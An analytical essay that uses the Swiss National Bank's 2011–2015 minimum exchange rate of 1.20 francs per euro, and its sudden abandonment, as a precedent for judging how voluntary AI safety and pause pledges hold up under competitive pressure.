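# The Swiss franc floor of 2011–2015 as a precedent for voluntary AI safety pledges under competitive pressure

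## What a currency floor and an AI safety pledge each promise

From September 2011 to January 2015, the Swiss National Bank, Switzerland's central bank, promised that one euro would cost at least 1.20 Swiss francs, then dropped the promise without warning. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if their safeguards fall short. One of them, Anthropic, promised to pause even if no other company did, and withdrew that promise in February 2026.

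No law required the central bank to set a floor or the companies to offer a pause. In both cases, how hard the promise was to keep depended largely on what others did. The question is whether AI safety pledges fail as the Swiss floor did, when other people's decisions make them harder to keep.

### An exchange rate with a floor under it

The Swiss quote their exchange rate as francs per euro, so the number falls when the franc gets stronger. A euro cost 1.67 francs in 2007 and only 1.02 at one point in 2011, according to *The Swiss decision to discontinue the exchange rate ceiling* (Delivorias, 2015), a briefing for the European Parliament. If a Swiss watchmaker had to sell a watch for 1,200 francs, a German shop would have paid about 720 euros for it at the 2007 rate and about 1,180 euros at the 2011 rate. The franc rose because investors who feared for their money elsewhere bought francs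 for safety, and this hurt Swiss exporters.

The central bank's brochure *The Swiss National Bank in Brief* explains that a rising franc also tends to lower prices and economic activity in Switzerland. The bank is legally required to keep prices stable, and it counts deflation, a sustained fall in the price level, as a failure to do so.

Switzerland has let the market set the value of the franc since the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. A central bank that dislikes the market rate can announce a peg, a promise to hold its currency at a stated rate against another. The Swiss central bank promised a floor, a one-sided peg that let the euro rise above 1.20 francs but not fall below it. The bank would have welcomed a rate of 1.25, since it thought the franc too strong even at 1.20. Delivorias calls the floor a ceiling because it capped the franc's value against the euro.

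The Swiss National Bank held the rate by intervention, which means buying or selling foreign currency to move or hold an exchange rate. In September 2011 it announced that it was ready to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities". While the bank was offering 1.20 francs for a euro, no one had a reason to sell for less.

The offer was believable in one respect, because the bank creates francs and could not run out of them. A central bank that props up a weak currency can run out, because it has to sell its limited reserves of foreign currency. *A Swiss lesson in time consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, contrasts the Swiss case with Britain's failure to hold up the pound in 1992. The Swiss bank could, however, end up with more euros than it wanted. For every 100 billion euros it held, a fall in the euro from 1.20 to 1.00 francs would cost it 20 billion francs.

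The Swiss National Bank could not run out of francs, so the floor could end only if the bank chose to end it. This makes the floor a closer precedent for AI pledges than the British case, because a company can always stop training a model and the only doubt is whether it will.

### A pledge to pause

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold by computing power, at models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first definition is looser but more useful for comparing pledges.

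Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework begins with a threshold, such as the ability to help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer must guard that model more closely against theft and limit what users can do with it.

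The pause applies when those safeguards are not ready, and it can cover release or training. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Its count includes Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite.

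Under the California law, large developers' safety pledges are no longer entirely voluntary. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it, or face civil penalties. But each company writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. The company therefore still decides whether to include a commitment to pause, and whether to remove it later.

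A pause is also much harder to check than a floor. Anyone with a trading screen could see whether the euro had slipped to 1.19 francs, but an AI developer largely judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic, which first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, conceded in February 2026 that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for the ability to do AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A pledge can therefore fail during an evaluation, and outsiders may never be able to tell when, whereas they can date the break of a currency floor to the minute.

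### Sincere when made, unattractive when due

A promise that was the best plan when it was made can become a bad one to keep, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who later won the Nobel prize in economics partly for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) retells one of their examples, about an empty stretch of coast exposed to tropical storms. Protecting a settlement there would cost more than the settlement is worth, so the government announces that it will never pay for protection. If people believe the announcement, they stay away, which is the best outcome. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the money, and people build because they can foresee that the government will then pay.

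In that story, nothing unexpected happens and the government wants the same thing as its citizens throughout. The academy stresses that the problem can arise without a shock or bad faith.

A pause pledge can have the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer promises to pause at a later date if its safeguards are not ready by then. If people believe the promise, the developer immediately gains 10 in trust from customers, recruits and regulators. It would lose 6 by pausing, so making and keeping the promise leaves it 4 better off than making no promise. By the later date, however, it already has the 10. If it would lose 6 by pausing and only 3 by breaking the promise, it breaks the promise. Anyone who can work this out in advance will not believe the promise, so the developer never gains the 10. The developer would do better if it stood to lose 7 by breaking the promise,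 because people would then believe it and the developer would end up with the net gain of 4.

The 3 and the 7 are exit costs, meaning what the promiser loses by abandoning a promise, whether in reputation, money or office. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) gives the example of a government that loses political capital when it changes a fixed exchange rate.

Credibility is the probability that other people assign to a promise being kept. It depends partly on the promiser's character and partly on circumstances. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* (1994), by the economists Allan Drazen and Paul Masson, argues that even a "tough" policymaker may abandon an announced policy if conditions get bad enough. In the invented example, an exit cost of 7 is enough to hold the developer to a pause that costs 6. If a competitor releases a comparable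 model and the pause now costs 12, the exit cost is no longer enough, even though the developer is just as honest as before.

This second route to a broken promise calls for a different remedy from the trap on the storm coast, which anyone could foresee. Making a promise harder to abandon deals with a foreseeable temptation, but in a severe and uncertain shock it may only hold the promiser to a ruinous course. The usual remedy for such shocks is an escape clause, a stated or understood condition under which the promiser may stop. Governments suspended the gold standard in crises on this reasoning. Obstfeld describes the idea as discipline in general, with discretion for unusually severe shocks.

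It matters whether the clause is stated or merely understood. The Swiss announcement of 2011 contained none. On the day the floor ended, Thomas Jordan, who chaired the bank's Governing Board, described it as an exceptional and temporary measure. A year later, in *The euro and Swiss monetary policy*, Jordan (2016) added that a minimum exchange rate "is not a long-term instrument". Perhaps investors should have understood that from the start, but outsiders will struggle to tell a condition the promiser states only afterwards from an excuse. AI frameworks raise a similar difficulty, since all twelve in METR's survey provide for their own revision.

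### Dependence in the terms and in the cost

A pledge may depend on competitors through its written terms. For example, a developer might promise to pause only if its main competitors pause too, which is a competitor-contingent commitment. If they carry on, the developer can also carry on without breaking its pledge. A unilateral pledge binds its maker whatever competitors do, but it may still depend on them through its cost, because each model they release during a pause makes the pause more expensive. A pledge that depends on competitors in either or both ways is rival-dependent.

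The cost of maintaining the Swiss floor depended on the European Central Bank, which sets monetary policy for the euro, but the floor's terms did not. The Swiss announcement mentioned neither that bank nor an end date. The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council of the ECB* (2011), issued the same day, is two sentences long. The council acknowledged the decision and noted that the Swiss had made it "under its responsibility", meaning their own, but offered no help and accepted no obligation.

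The European Central Bank's policy nevertheless did much to determine how many euros the Swiss National Bank had to buy to hold the floor. When the European Central Bank loosens monetary policy, euro assets pay less and some investors exchange euros for francs. To keep the euro at 1.20 francs or above, the Swiss National Bank has to buy the euros they sell. Jordan (2015), in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, explained the exit by the widening gap between the monetary policies of the major currency areas. Three months later he told the bank's shareholders, in Jordan (2015), *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, that holding the floor would have required permanent interventions "of rapidly increasing magnitude". Jordan was explaining his own bank's decision to break its promise, so his reasons deserve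 some caution. Money and Banking puts more weight on political resistance within Switzerland to the bank's growing euro holdings.

If the Swiss National Bank had promised to hold the floor at 1.20 francs per euro unless the European Central Bank began buying government bonds on a large scale, it could have abandoned the floor in 2015 without breaking its word. But investors in 2011 would have had a second institution to worry about, so the promise would probably have calmed them less. A developer that makes its pause conditional on competitors faces much the same trade-off, because it can end the pause more easily later but makes a weaker promise now.

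In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford argues that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if none did. Everyone benefits if every company keeps to strong safety practices, but a company that skips them moves faster and may take the market, so what a company loses by keeping its pledge depends on what its competitors do. He gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford thinks companies lose little by abandoning a pledge, since they can withdraw at any time and face few immediate repercussions, but that they could lose more if governments and the public paid attention.

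AI companies are more clearly rivals than the European Central Bank and the Swiss were. The ECB was not competing with the Swiss and had no stake in seeing their floor fail. It set policy for a far larger economy, so a decision in Zurich was unlikely to change its course. AI developers compete for the same customers and watch one another closely, so one company's pause could make another more or less likely to pause, but the Swiss floor provides no evidence about that effect.

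### What one episode can support

No published work appears to compare the Swiss floor with AI safety pledges, so the argument has to rely on analogies, taken one at a time. One currency episode can show how a promise fails, but not how often promises fail.

A single example of how a pledge fails is still useful because it can refute a general claim. Before 2015, it was reasonable to think that a central bank holding its currency down in an economy with falling prices could do so for as long as it liked. Money and Banking takes the Swiss exit as proof that even a pledge to buy foreign currency without limit may lack credibility. The episode also suggests what to look for in the record of AI pledges, above all whether the burden of keeping a promise grows because of other people's decisions while the consequences of abandoning it stay the same.

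Estimating a failure rate would require counting the pegs that lasted as well as those that broke. Switzerland alone has had two temporary floors in forty years, by Jordan's count, the earlier one set against the German mark in October 1978. The 2011 floor is famous because of how it ended, so it would be circular to pick it for its ending and then conclude that such promises end that way. Even if the mechanism is real, some of its parts may be missing for AI pledges. Investors who doubted the floor could buy francs, which made the floor more expensive to keep. People who doubt an AI company's pledge have no equally direct way to make it harder to keep.

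## 2011 to 2014: why markets came to believe the Swiss floor

### A month of weaker measures

The Swiss National Bank set the floor after a month of trying other ways to deter investors from buying francs as a refuge from the euro area's debt crisis. In early August 2011, the franc's inflation-adjusted value against the currencies of Switzerland's trading partners was almost 40% above its average since 1990. At its previous peak, in 1995, it had been only 12% above that average, according to Danthine (2011), *Market volatility, Swiss National Bank liquidity measures and foreign exchange reserves*, a speech by a member of the bank's Governing Board.

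On 3 August the bank cut its interest rate target almost to zero and began to flood the banking system with francs. Sight deposits, the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank, rose from about 30 billion francs to more than 250 billion in five weeks. The bank wanted francs to yield so little that foreigners would stop buying them. At one point the three-month interest rate implied by currency swaps fell to minus 1.5% a year, but an investor who feared that the euro might break up could consider that a modest price for safety.

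The measures worked for a few weeks. Thomasson and Bosley (2011) reported in *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* that the franc fell by some 18%, then jumped again at the end of August. On 5 September the economy minister, Johann Schneider-Ammann, publicly called on the bank to act, and lobby groups were already asking for a temporary exchange rate target.

The bank's main fear was deflation. A central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but they were already at zero. Annual inflation turned negative in October 2011, and consumer prices were on average 0.7% lower in 2012 than in 2011. The Swiss National Bank's *105th Annual Report 2012* (2013) states that the bank had seen no alternative. The bank had an interest in saying so, but at least one outsider agreed at the time. Alessandro Bee, an economist at the bank Sarasin, told Thomasson and Bosley that the central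 bank had its back against the wall, which he took as a reason not to bet against it.

### What the bank promised on 6 September 2011

The announcement was six sentences long. News reports that day, such as TradeArabia's *Swiss currency move stuns world markets* (2011), called its wording some of the strongest any central bank had used in the modern era.

The Swiss National Bank wrote that "with immediate effect" it would "no longer tolerate" a rate below 1.20 francs per euro. It was promising a result, with no margin and no averaging over weeks or months. Central banks more often promise to aim for something, such as low inflation over the next few years, which leaves room for a miss.

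The Swiss National Bank said it would enforce the minimum rate "with the utmost determination". Determination can't be measured, and the phrase added nothing to the bank's obligations. But it gave the bank's leaders wording they could repeat, and quietly dropping it would have started rumours.

The floor relied on the Swiss National Bank being "prepared to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities". If the bank had named a budget of 100 billion francs, for example, investors could have watched the money run down and bought francs shortly before it ran out. Naming no limit removed that reason to attack. The offer could also save money, because a bank that convinces investors it will buy may not have to buy much. The franc fell about 8% against the euro almost immediately.

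In the announcement's only conditional sentence, the bank said it would take "further measures" if the economy and the risk of deflation required them. It gave no end date and named no circumstances in which the floor would lapse. The bank justified the floor by the franc's "massive overvaluation" and the threat of deflation, but it did not make these conditions for keeping the floor, though a careful reader might have concluded that the floor could go once they had passed. The International Monetary Fund came closer to stating an exit condition in May 2013, when it advised the bank to keep the floor as long as recovery was not clearly assured and price stability was not under threat. This advice, which appears in the Swiss National Bank's *106th Annual Report 2013*, did not bind the bank.

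Nor did anyone else share the obligation, since the European Central Bank had merely taken note of the decision.

The Swiss National Bank kept the floor after a change of chairman. Philipp Hildebrand, who chaired the Governing Board when the bank set the floor in September 2011, resigned on 9 January 2012, and Thomas Jordan took over. The bank had reaffirmed the floor at its policy meetings in September and December 2011 (Swiss National Bank, *Annual Report 2011*, 2012), and it did so every quarter under Jordan. In April 2012 he told shareholders that he would keep enforcing it with the same "utmost determination" (Swissinfo, *Central bank determined to stop franc rising*).

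### Buying euros with new francs

If a commercial bank in Frankfurt wanted to sell 100 million euros and no private buyer would pay 1.20 francs per euro, the Swiss National Bank would buy them by crediting 120 million newly created francs to the seller's sight deposit. Its assets and liabilities would each grow by 120 million francs, and it would invest the euros, mostly in government bonds. It kept this offer open to well over 100 banks around the world, and its staff watched the market from Sunday evening to Friday evening.

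These purchases had a more lasting effect than the operations of August 2011, when the bank provided many of the francs through loans and swaps that reverse after a few weeks or months. When the bank buys euros outright, it keeps the euros, and the francs it creates stay in the system. Moser (2013), another of the bank's officials, called this "permanent liquidity" in the speech *Implementation and impact of monetary policy*. By mid-2012 there was so much of it that the bank stopped making temporary loans of francs.

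When a central bank defends a weak currency, investors can foresee its reserves running out, so each has a reason to sell the currency before the others do. The Swiss National Bank defended its floor by selling francs, which it could create without limit, so investors had no such reason to rush. Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2015), in *Did Markets Anticipate the Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap?*, drew the same contrast and concluded that such a promise is "in principle, always credible". Mirkov worked at the Swiss National Bank.

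In practice, a central bank has reasons to limit how much money it creates. Creating too much usually raises prices, but in 2012 the bank forecast no risk of inflation. Losses on foreign currency were a more serious concern. A private company holding 100 billion euros could insure itself against a fall in the euro, but Danthine explained that the central bank could not, because hedging would mean buying francs, which would undo the intervention. The bank had already lost about 21 billion francs in 2010, before the floor existed, largely on foreign currency. Mirkov and colleagues thought that losses large enough to wipe out the bank's capital would be harmless for a while, since a central bank can still pay its bills with money it creates, but that persistently negative capital might lead people to doubt the policy.

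Low interest rates also helped push up house prices and mortgage lending in Switzerland, and the Swiss National Bank repeatedly warned of the risk to financial stability.

### 188 billion francs in 2012, then nothing

The floor needed little support at first. The bank bought 17.8 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2011 to hold the floor and counter the franc's overvaluation, according to Central Banking's *SNB spent $19.6 billion maintaining minimum exchange rate*. The next year it bought more than ten times as much. The following figures, in billions of francs, come from the bank's accounts.

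| Year | Foreign currency bought to weaken the franc | Currency reserves at year-end, including gold |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.8 | 314 |
| 2012 | 187.6 | 485 |
| 2013 | 0 | 477 |

The Swiss National Bank's foreign currency purchases in 2012 came to nearly a third of Switzerland's annual economic output, according to Dukascopy's *Swiss central bank spends $199 billion in 2012 on foreign currencies*. It made most of them between May and August, when Greek politics were in turmoil, the Spanish bank Bankia needed a 19 billion euro rescue, and investors openly doubted that the monetary union would survive. The euro stayed just above 1.20 francs for months while the Swiss National Bank bought all the euros that sellers offered. Sight deposits, which had averaged 219 billion francs between January and May, passed 370 billion by September.

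Then the selling stopped, mainly because of a decision by the European Central Bank. On 6 September 2012, a year to the day after the Swiss announcement, the bank set out a programme to buy unlimited quantities of bonds issued by the crisis-hit countries, under certain conditions. The programme was meant to save the euro, but it also relieved the pressure on Switzerland, because a break-up of the euro now looked less likely and fewer people wanted francs as protection against it. The euro rose to 1.21 francs, and sight deposits stayed level for the rest of the year.

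The euro stayed above 1.20 francs throughout 2013, and the bank bought nothing to defend the floor. Its reserves shrank slightly, but only because the price of gold fell. The pause in purchases lasted until December 2014, according to MarketPulse's *Swiss National Bank Purchases Drive Reserves to Record High*. The bank seldom confirmed an intervention, so outsiders could only estimate the amounts at the time. Analysts did this from sight deposits and reserves, as MarketPulse explained in a later report.

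The bank still held the euros it had bought in 2012 after the pressure eased. Its foreign exchange reserves were worth over 427 billion francs in December 2012, according to Swissinfo's *National bank reports renewed profit*. If those currencies had lost a tenth of their value against the franc, the bank would have lost about 43 billion francs, or seven times its profit for that year. Maintaining the floor cost nothing from day to day in the calm of 2013, but giving it up could still have caused a loss on these reserves.

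### Reading belief from option prices

Investors who doubted the floor could bet against it by buying put options, which give the right to sell euros on a later date at a fixed price. If that price is 1.15 francs and the floor still holds on that date, the option is worthless, because anyone can sell euros for at least 1.20. Yet such options traded at a positive price for as long as the floor existed. Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, took this as proof that investors never fully trusted the bank.

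Estimating a break probability, the chance that the floor ends within a given period, from the price of a put requires an assumption about where the euro would go afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring interest, that a put with a strike of 1.15 costs 0.015 francs per euro. If investors expect the euro to drop to 1.00 when the floor breaks, the put would pay 0.15 francs, and its price implies a break probability of 10%. If they expect the euro to drop only to 1.10, the put would pay 0.05 francs, and the same price implies 30%.

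In *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor* (2016), the economist Urban Jermann assumed that a floor once abandoned would not return and that the euro would fall to its "shadow" rate, the rate the market would have set without the floor. For each of 848 trading days, he jointly estimated the floor's survival probability, the shadow rate and that rate's volatility by choosing the values that best reproduced the exchange rate and the prices of four three-month options.

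In the first few months after September 2011, the estimated chance that the floor would last another three months was typically below 75%. It rose to around 90% in mid-2012, fell to about 75% late that year, and peaked at 95% in August 2014. The shadow rate, which is the estimated exchange rate without the floor, was as low as about 1.00 franc per euro in the second quarter of 2012, roughly 20 centimes below the actual rate.

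In the early months, investors priced the floor as if it had a 75% chance of surviving the next three months. If that chance stayed the same every quarter, the floor would have about a 32% chance of surviving a year (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so it would probably be gone by then. When investors were most confident, the quarterly chance was 95%, which on the same assumption gives about 81% for a year and still leaves a nearly one in five chance that the floor would be gone.

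Jermann's estimates did respond to at least one threat to the floor. In November 2014 the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have required the central bank to hold 20% of its assets in gold and never sell it. The bank could hardly have kept buying euros under that rule, because it would have had to buy gold alongside them. The estimated probability that the floor would survive fell from over 95% in early August to around 75% in mid-October, shortly before a poll showed a small lead for the initiative. It had recovered to about 90% by late November, and voters rejected the initiative on the 30th.

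### Why the estimates disagree

Hertrich and Zimmermann found the floor much less credible. They estimated a 50% probability that it would break within three months, both when the bank introduced it and again in spring 2012. The probability dropped to about 35% after the European Central Bank published the details of its bond programme, and moved between zero and 30% from early 2013. After August 2014 it jumped to 40% and then to nearly 50%, where it stayed until the bank dropped the floor in January 2015.

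A third set of estimates comes from the Bank for International Settlements. In *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015*, Funke, Loermann and Moessner (2017) tried to estimate the probability of a break without a theory of what would follow one. They used the fact that investors can combine call options, which are rights to buy, into a package that pays only if the euro ends up in a narrow range. For example, buying one call with a strike of 1.14 and one of 1.16 while selling two of 1.15 gives a package that pays only between 1.14 and 1.16. The package's price indicates how likely investors think that outcome is. Repeating this for every range produces a complete probability distribution, and the part below 1.20 is the break probability.

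The table compares the three studies' break probabilities over three months. Jermann's are 100% minus his survival probabilities.

| Period | Jermann | Hertrich and Zimmermann | Funke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2012 | about 10% | about 50% | close to 50% |
| 2013 to mid-2014 | falling from about 25% to 5% | 0 to 30% | 15 to 35% |
| Final weeks | around 20% | about 50% | 45 to 50% |

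Much of the gap between Jermann's probability estimates and those of Hertrich and Zimmermann comes from the different drops they assumed. Hertrich and Zimmermann assumed that the bank would replace the floor with a lower one that everybody believed in, which their model put at about 1.15 in late 2014. With such a small drop, only a high probability could explain the price of a put. Jermann assumed that the floor would vanish altogether, which in mid-2012 meant a drop to about 1.00, so a low probability was enough.

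Jermann's assumption seems the better one for mid-2012. Market pressure was pushing the euro towards 1.00 francs, so a new floor at 1.15 would have left the bank buying euros much as before, and with less credibility after retreating once. When the bank did abandon the floor, the average rate that options implied for a month ahead fell to around 1.05, well below any modestly lower floor. Investors in 2012 could not have known that, however, and some may have expected a lower floor.

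Hertrich and Zimmermann objected that Jermann found high credibility in the months when the actual rate was furthest from his shadow rate, a gap that other researchers have treated as a sign of low credibility. Jermann would probably answer that the bank was buying euros on a huge scale at the time, and he suggests that these visible purchases made investors more confident. But this does not easily explain why his estimate of the floor's chance of survival fell back to 75% in late 2012, just after the danger had receded. The trade-off may also have contributed to that fall, because the estimated shadow rate was by then close to 1.20, and when the potential drop is smaller, the same put price implies a higher probability of a break.

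Funke and colleagues' estimates of the probability that the floor would break have a different weakness. The market quotes options at only a few strike prices, so the researchers filled the gaps with a smooth curve, and one of their two methods always produces a rough bell shape. When the euro trades at 1.20 francs, a bell centred there has about half its area below 1.20, almost regardless of what investors think of the Swiss National Bank. The estimated probabilities follow the exchange rate closely, with a statistical fit of between 83% and 94% depending on the option's maturity. The researchers interpret this as credibility weakening when the euro neared the floor, but some of it is probably an effect of the curve. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a fall to 1.19 from a fall to 1.00.

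They concluded that the market gave the floor "some credibility", because the probability of a break never went much above 50%. That standard is generous, because a promise with a 40% chance of failing within three months would pass it. Their estimates of the probability of a break within twelve months are more informative, and these were mostly between 35% and 45% even in the calm period up to November 2014.

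All three studies may share a bias, because option prices include a risk premium. Investors pay more for an option, as they do for insurance, than the payoff they expect on average. Probabilities extracted from option prices therefore reflect both what investors believe and how much they dislike the outcome. Francs tend to gain value when other investments are doing badly, so a put that pays off when the franc soars is especially valuable. For this reason, Mirkov and colleagues noted that option prices likely overstate somewhat the chance of a euro below 1.20. The effect appears to be small. Funke and colleagues adjusted their distributions for a reasonable degree of risk aversion and found a negligible difference while the floor was in place. The risk premium cannot explain why one study arrives at 10% and another at 50%.

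### Words and quiet markets

The bank's statements alone seem to have had some effect. Mirkov and colleagues found 14 speeches in which Hildebrand or Jordan used the words "utmost determination". They used option prices to estimate the range that had an 80% chance of containing the future exchange rate. After controlling for market nervousness, the euro crisis and other influences, they found that the range was 0.004 to 0.0055 francs narrower on the days of those speeches. The sample is small, and the bank chose when to give the speeches. A narrower range also means less uncertainty in both directions, which is not quite the same as more confidence in the floor. Still, they concluded that the repetition probably strengthened the floor's credibility, and that it made an exit look less likely than it was.

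Quiet markets probably did more to make investors believe in the floor. When Jermann's estimate of its chance of surviving another quarter reached 95% in August 2014, the bank had not needed to buy euros to defend it for nearly two years, and the shadow rate was close to 1.20. Investors were judging a promise that was easy to keep at the time. If how hard a promise is to keep depends on what others do, trust gained in quiet periods is weak evidence about the next test. Even that trust was short-term, since a 95% chance of survival each quarter compounds to only about 50% over the forty months the floor lasted.

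## December 2014 to January 2015: why the Swiss National Bank gave up the floor

### From the gold vote to the exit

The quiet period that had made the floor look safe ended in the second half of 2014. The United States seemed close to raising interest rates while the European Central Bank was loosening policy further, so investors moved from euros into dollars. The franc also fell against the dollar, but it rose slowly against the euro towards the 1.20 limit. Jordan (2015), in *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy*, told shareholders in April 2015 that the weak euro had not yet cast doubt on the floor, and the bank left its policy unchanged in mid-December.

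Moser (2015) dated the strain slightly earlier, to mid-November, when trading between euros and francs picked up sharply. On 30 November voters rejected the gold initiative, which removed one threat to the floor while this strain was growing.

Shortly after the December meeting, Russia's economic crisis worsened and investors bought francs for safety, so the bank again had to buy foreign currency on a large scale. On 18 December the Swiss National Bank (2014) announced that from 22 January it would charge commercial banks 0.25% a year on sight deposits above a threshold, to make francs less attractive to hold. It also reaffirmed the floor, repeating the phrases "utmost determination" and "unlimited quantities" from 2011. The pressure eased, then returned early in the new year.

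On 5 January a television interviewer asked Jordan whether the bank could still buy without limit, given the new charge. "Yes, we still can," he replied, and called the floor "absolutely central" (Bosley, *SNB’s Main Scenario Is for Greece to Remain in Euro, Jordan Says*). He added that a stronger franc would necessarily push inflation further below zero. In an interview broadcast on 13 January, Danthine, the bank's vice-chairman, called the floor a "pillar" of monetary policy. Asked whether European bond-buying could make it harder to defend, he said that this was very possible (ForexLive, 2015). The euro was then trading at 1.2009 francs.

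Investors expected the European Central Bank to decide on large purchases of government bonds at its meeting on 22 January. A week before that meeting, on 15 January, the Swiss National Bank dropped the floor in an unscheduled decision and raised the charge on sight deposits to 0.75%.

Bloomberg surveyed 22 economists between 9 and 14 January. None expected the floor to end in 2015, and only four expected this in 2016, according to Treasury & Risk (2015). Option prices had implied a 20 to 50% chance of a break within three months, so some investors were paying for protection against a break that none of the surveyed economists expected that soon.

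### Jordan's reasons in January and in April

In his prepared remarks on 15 January, Jordan said the floor was "no longer justified". The franc was less overvalued than in 2011, the economy had had time to adjust, and the falling euro had pulled the franc down against the dollar. He did not mention how many euros the bank was buying.

These reasons are weak on their own. In the same remarks, Jordan cited a forecast of slightly negative inflation and said that cheaper oil would lower it further, yet the bank had set the floor to prevent deflation. In The Money Illusion's *The SNB on the SNB’s recent move* (2015), the economist Scott Sumner quoted the passage about the floor's success and asked, in effect, why anyone would end a policy that had worked. The franc's fall against the dollar also doesn't explain why the bank gave up a floor altogether. investingLive's *SNB’s zurbruegg in newspaper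 Blick* (2015) reported that Fritz Zurbrügg, the third member of the Governing Board, told the newspaper Blick that the bank had considered linking the franc to both the euro and the dollar. With such a link, the franc would not have had to fall as far as the euro.

By April, Jordan was making a stronger argument. He told shareholders that, unlike in 2012, monetary policy in the United States and the euro area was diverging, so holding the floor would require permanent, growing purchases of foreign currency. These might expand the bank's balance sheet to several times Switzerland's GDP. A balance sheet that large, he argued, would make it harder for the bank to take further measures when needed and to withdraw all the francs it had created once conditions returned to normal.

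*Swiss monetary policy facts... and fiction* (Danthine, 2015) reports that the bank's foreign currency holdings grew from about 220 billion francs in August 2011 to 490 billion at the end of 2014, roughly 75% of GDP. Its whole balance sheet exceeded 90% of GDP, already a higher share than at any other major central bank. Danthine compared each expansion to exercising a financial option, because it left the bank less room to expand again later. He also dismissed as a fiction, found mostly among academics, the idea that a central bank can expand its balance sheet without limit and without risk, although the bank had promised for more than three years to buy foreign currency without limit.

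In a newspaper interview just after the exit, Jordan also disclosed that the bank had long discussed the conditions for abandoning the floor, according to Swissinfo's *SNB president defends shock move*. One condition was that diverging monetary policies would require larger interventions. The Governing Board therefore had an escape clause that depended on other central banks' policies, but it had not published it.

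Investors who inferred the exit conditions from public statements would have got them wrong. In February 2014, Danthine said that inflation would have to rise significantly and pressure on the franc would have to ease noticeably before the bank withdrew the floor (investingLive, 2014). When the bank withdrew it in January 2015, inflation was falling and the pressure was intense. Few people had thought that Jordan's "exceptional and temporary measure" would last for ever, but anyone who believed Danthine would have expected it to end once it was no longer needed.

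### Why the bank gave no warning

If the bank had announced on 8 January that the floor would end a week later, and everyone had expected the euro to fall to 1.00 francs, an investor could have sold the bank a million euros for 1.2 million francs, waited a week, and bought back 1.2 million euros. The bank would have lost money on every such trade, and it would have had to either accept them all, at great expense, or end the floor immediately.

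A hint would have had much the same effect. Danthine had praised the floor about 60 hours before the bank dropped it, and Jordan defended him by saying that communication cannot change before the decision is public. Jordan also said that the board had become convinced that the floor had to go only in the last few days, so both men may have meant what they said. But the board would have used the same words whether it intended to keep the floor for another year or another week, so its reassurances gave investors no evidence of its plans when they most wanted it.

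Moser said the secrecy was also meant to prevent any market participant from gaining an advantage from early information. The bank was sensitive about this. Hildebrand had resigned as chairman in 2012 after it emerged that his wife had made large currency trades around the time the bank introduced the floor. Miroslav Singer, then governor of the Czech central bank, thought this had made the Swiss "over-anxious", according to Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided ‘enormous’ speculative attack, says SNB’s Jordan*. His own bank was holding a floor of 27 koruna to the euro, and he did not think anyone wanted a similar surprise from it. Jordan replied that the cases were not comparable because investors around the world use the franc as a refuge.

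The bank does not seem to have thought it owed other institutions notice either. ForexLive's *In hindsight, were there clues the SNB would remove the peg* (2015) reported that when journalists asked Jordan whether he should have told other central banks or the International Monetary Fund, he answered that the bank was independent and responsible for its own decisions.

### 100 billion francs in a month

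Zurbrügg gave the most specific figure for the cost of keeping the floor. He told Blick (in a remark also carried by The Local) that the bank would have spent about 100 billion francs in January alone if it had continued. It had spent 188 billion in all of 2012, the worst year for the floor until then.

Outsiders could not see this at the time. On the day of the exit, Daragh Maher, a currency strategist at HSBC, found the decision surprising partly because intervention "had not been especially large lately", according to Euromoney's *SNB abandons euro peg ahead of expected ECB QE*. The accounts later made Zurbrügg's estimate believable. MarketPulse reported that the Swiss National Bank bought 86.1 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2015, the "vast majority" of it in January. These figures do not prove his estimate, because some of the January purchases may have come after the 15th.

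If the bank spent 100 billion francs on euros at 1.20 francs per euro, it would receive 83.3 billion euros. If the rate then settled at 1.00, those euros would be worth 83.3 billion francs, a loss of 16.7 billion, or a sixth of what the bank spent. At Zurbrügg's pace, each month of delay would have added a loss of that size if the floor was going to end anyway.

The balance sheet would have taken longer to reach Jordan's "several times GDP". Danthine's figures imply a GDP of about 650 billion francs. A year of purchases at 100 billion a month would have added 1,200 billion and brought the balance sheet to about 2.7 times GDP. If the euro had then fallen to 1.00 franc, the bank would have lost 200 billion francs on the new purchases alone. The danger was real if purchases were going to continue at the pace of January 2015.

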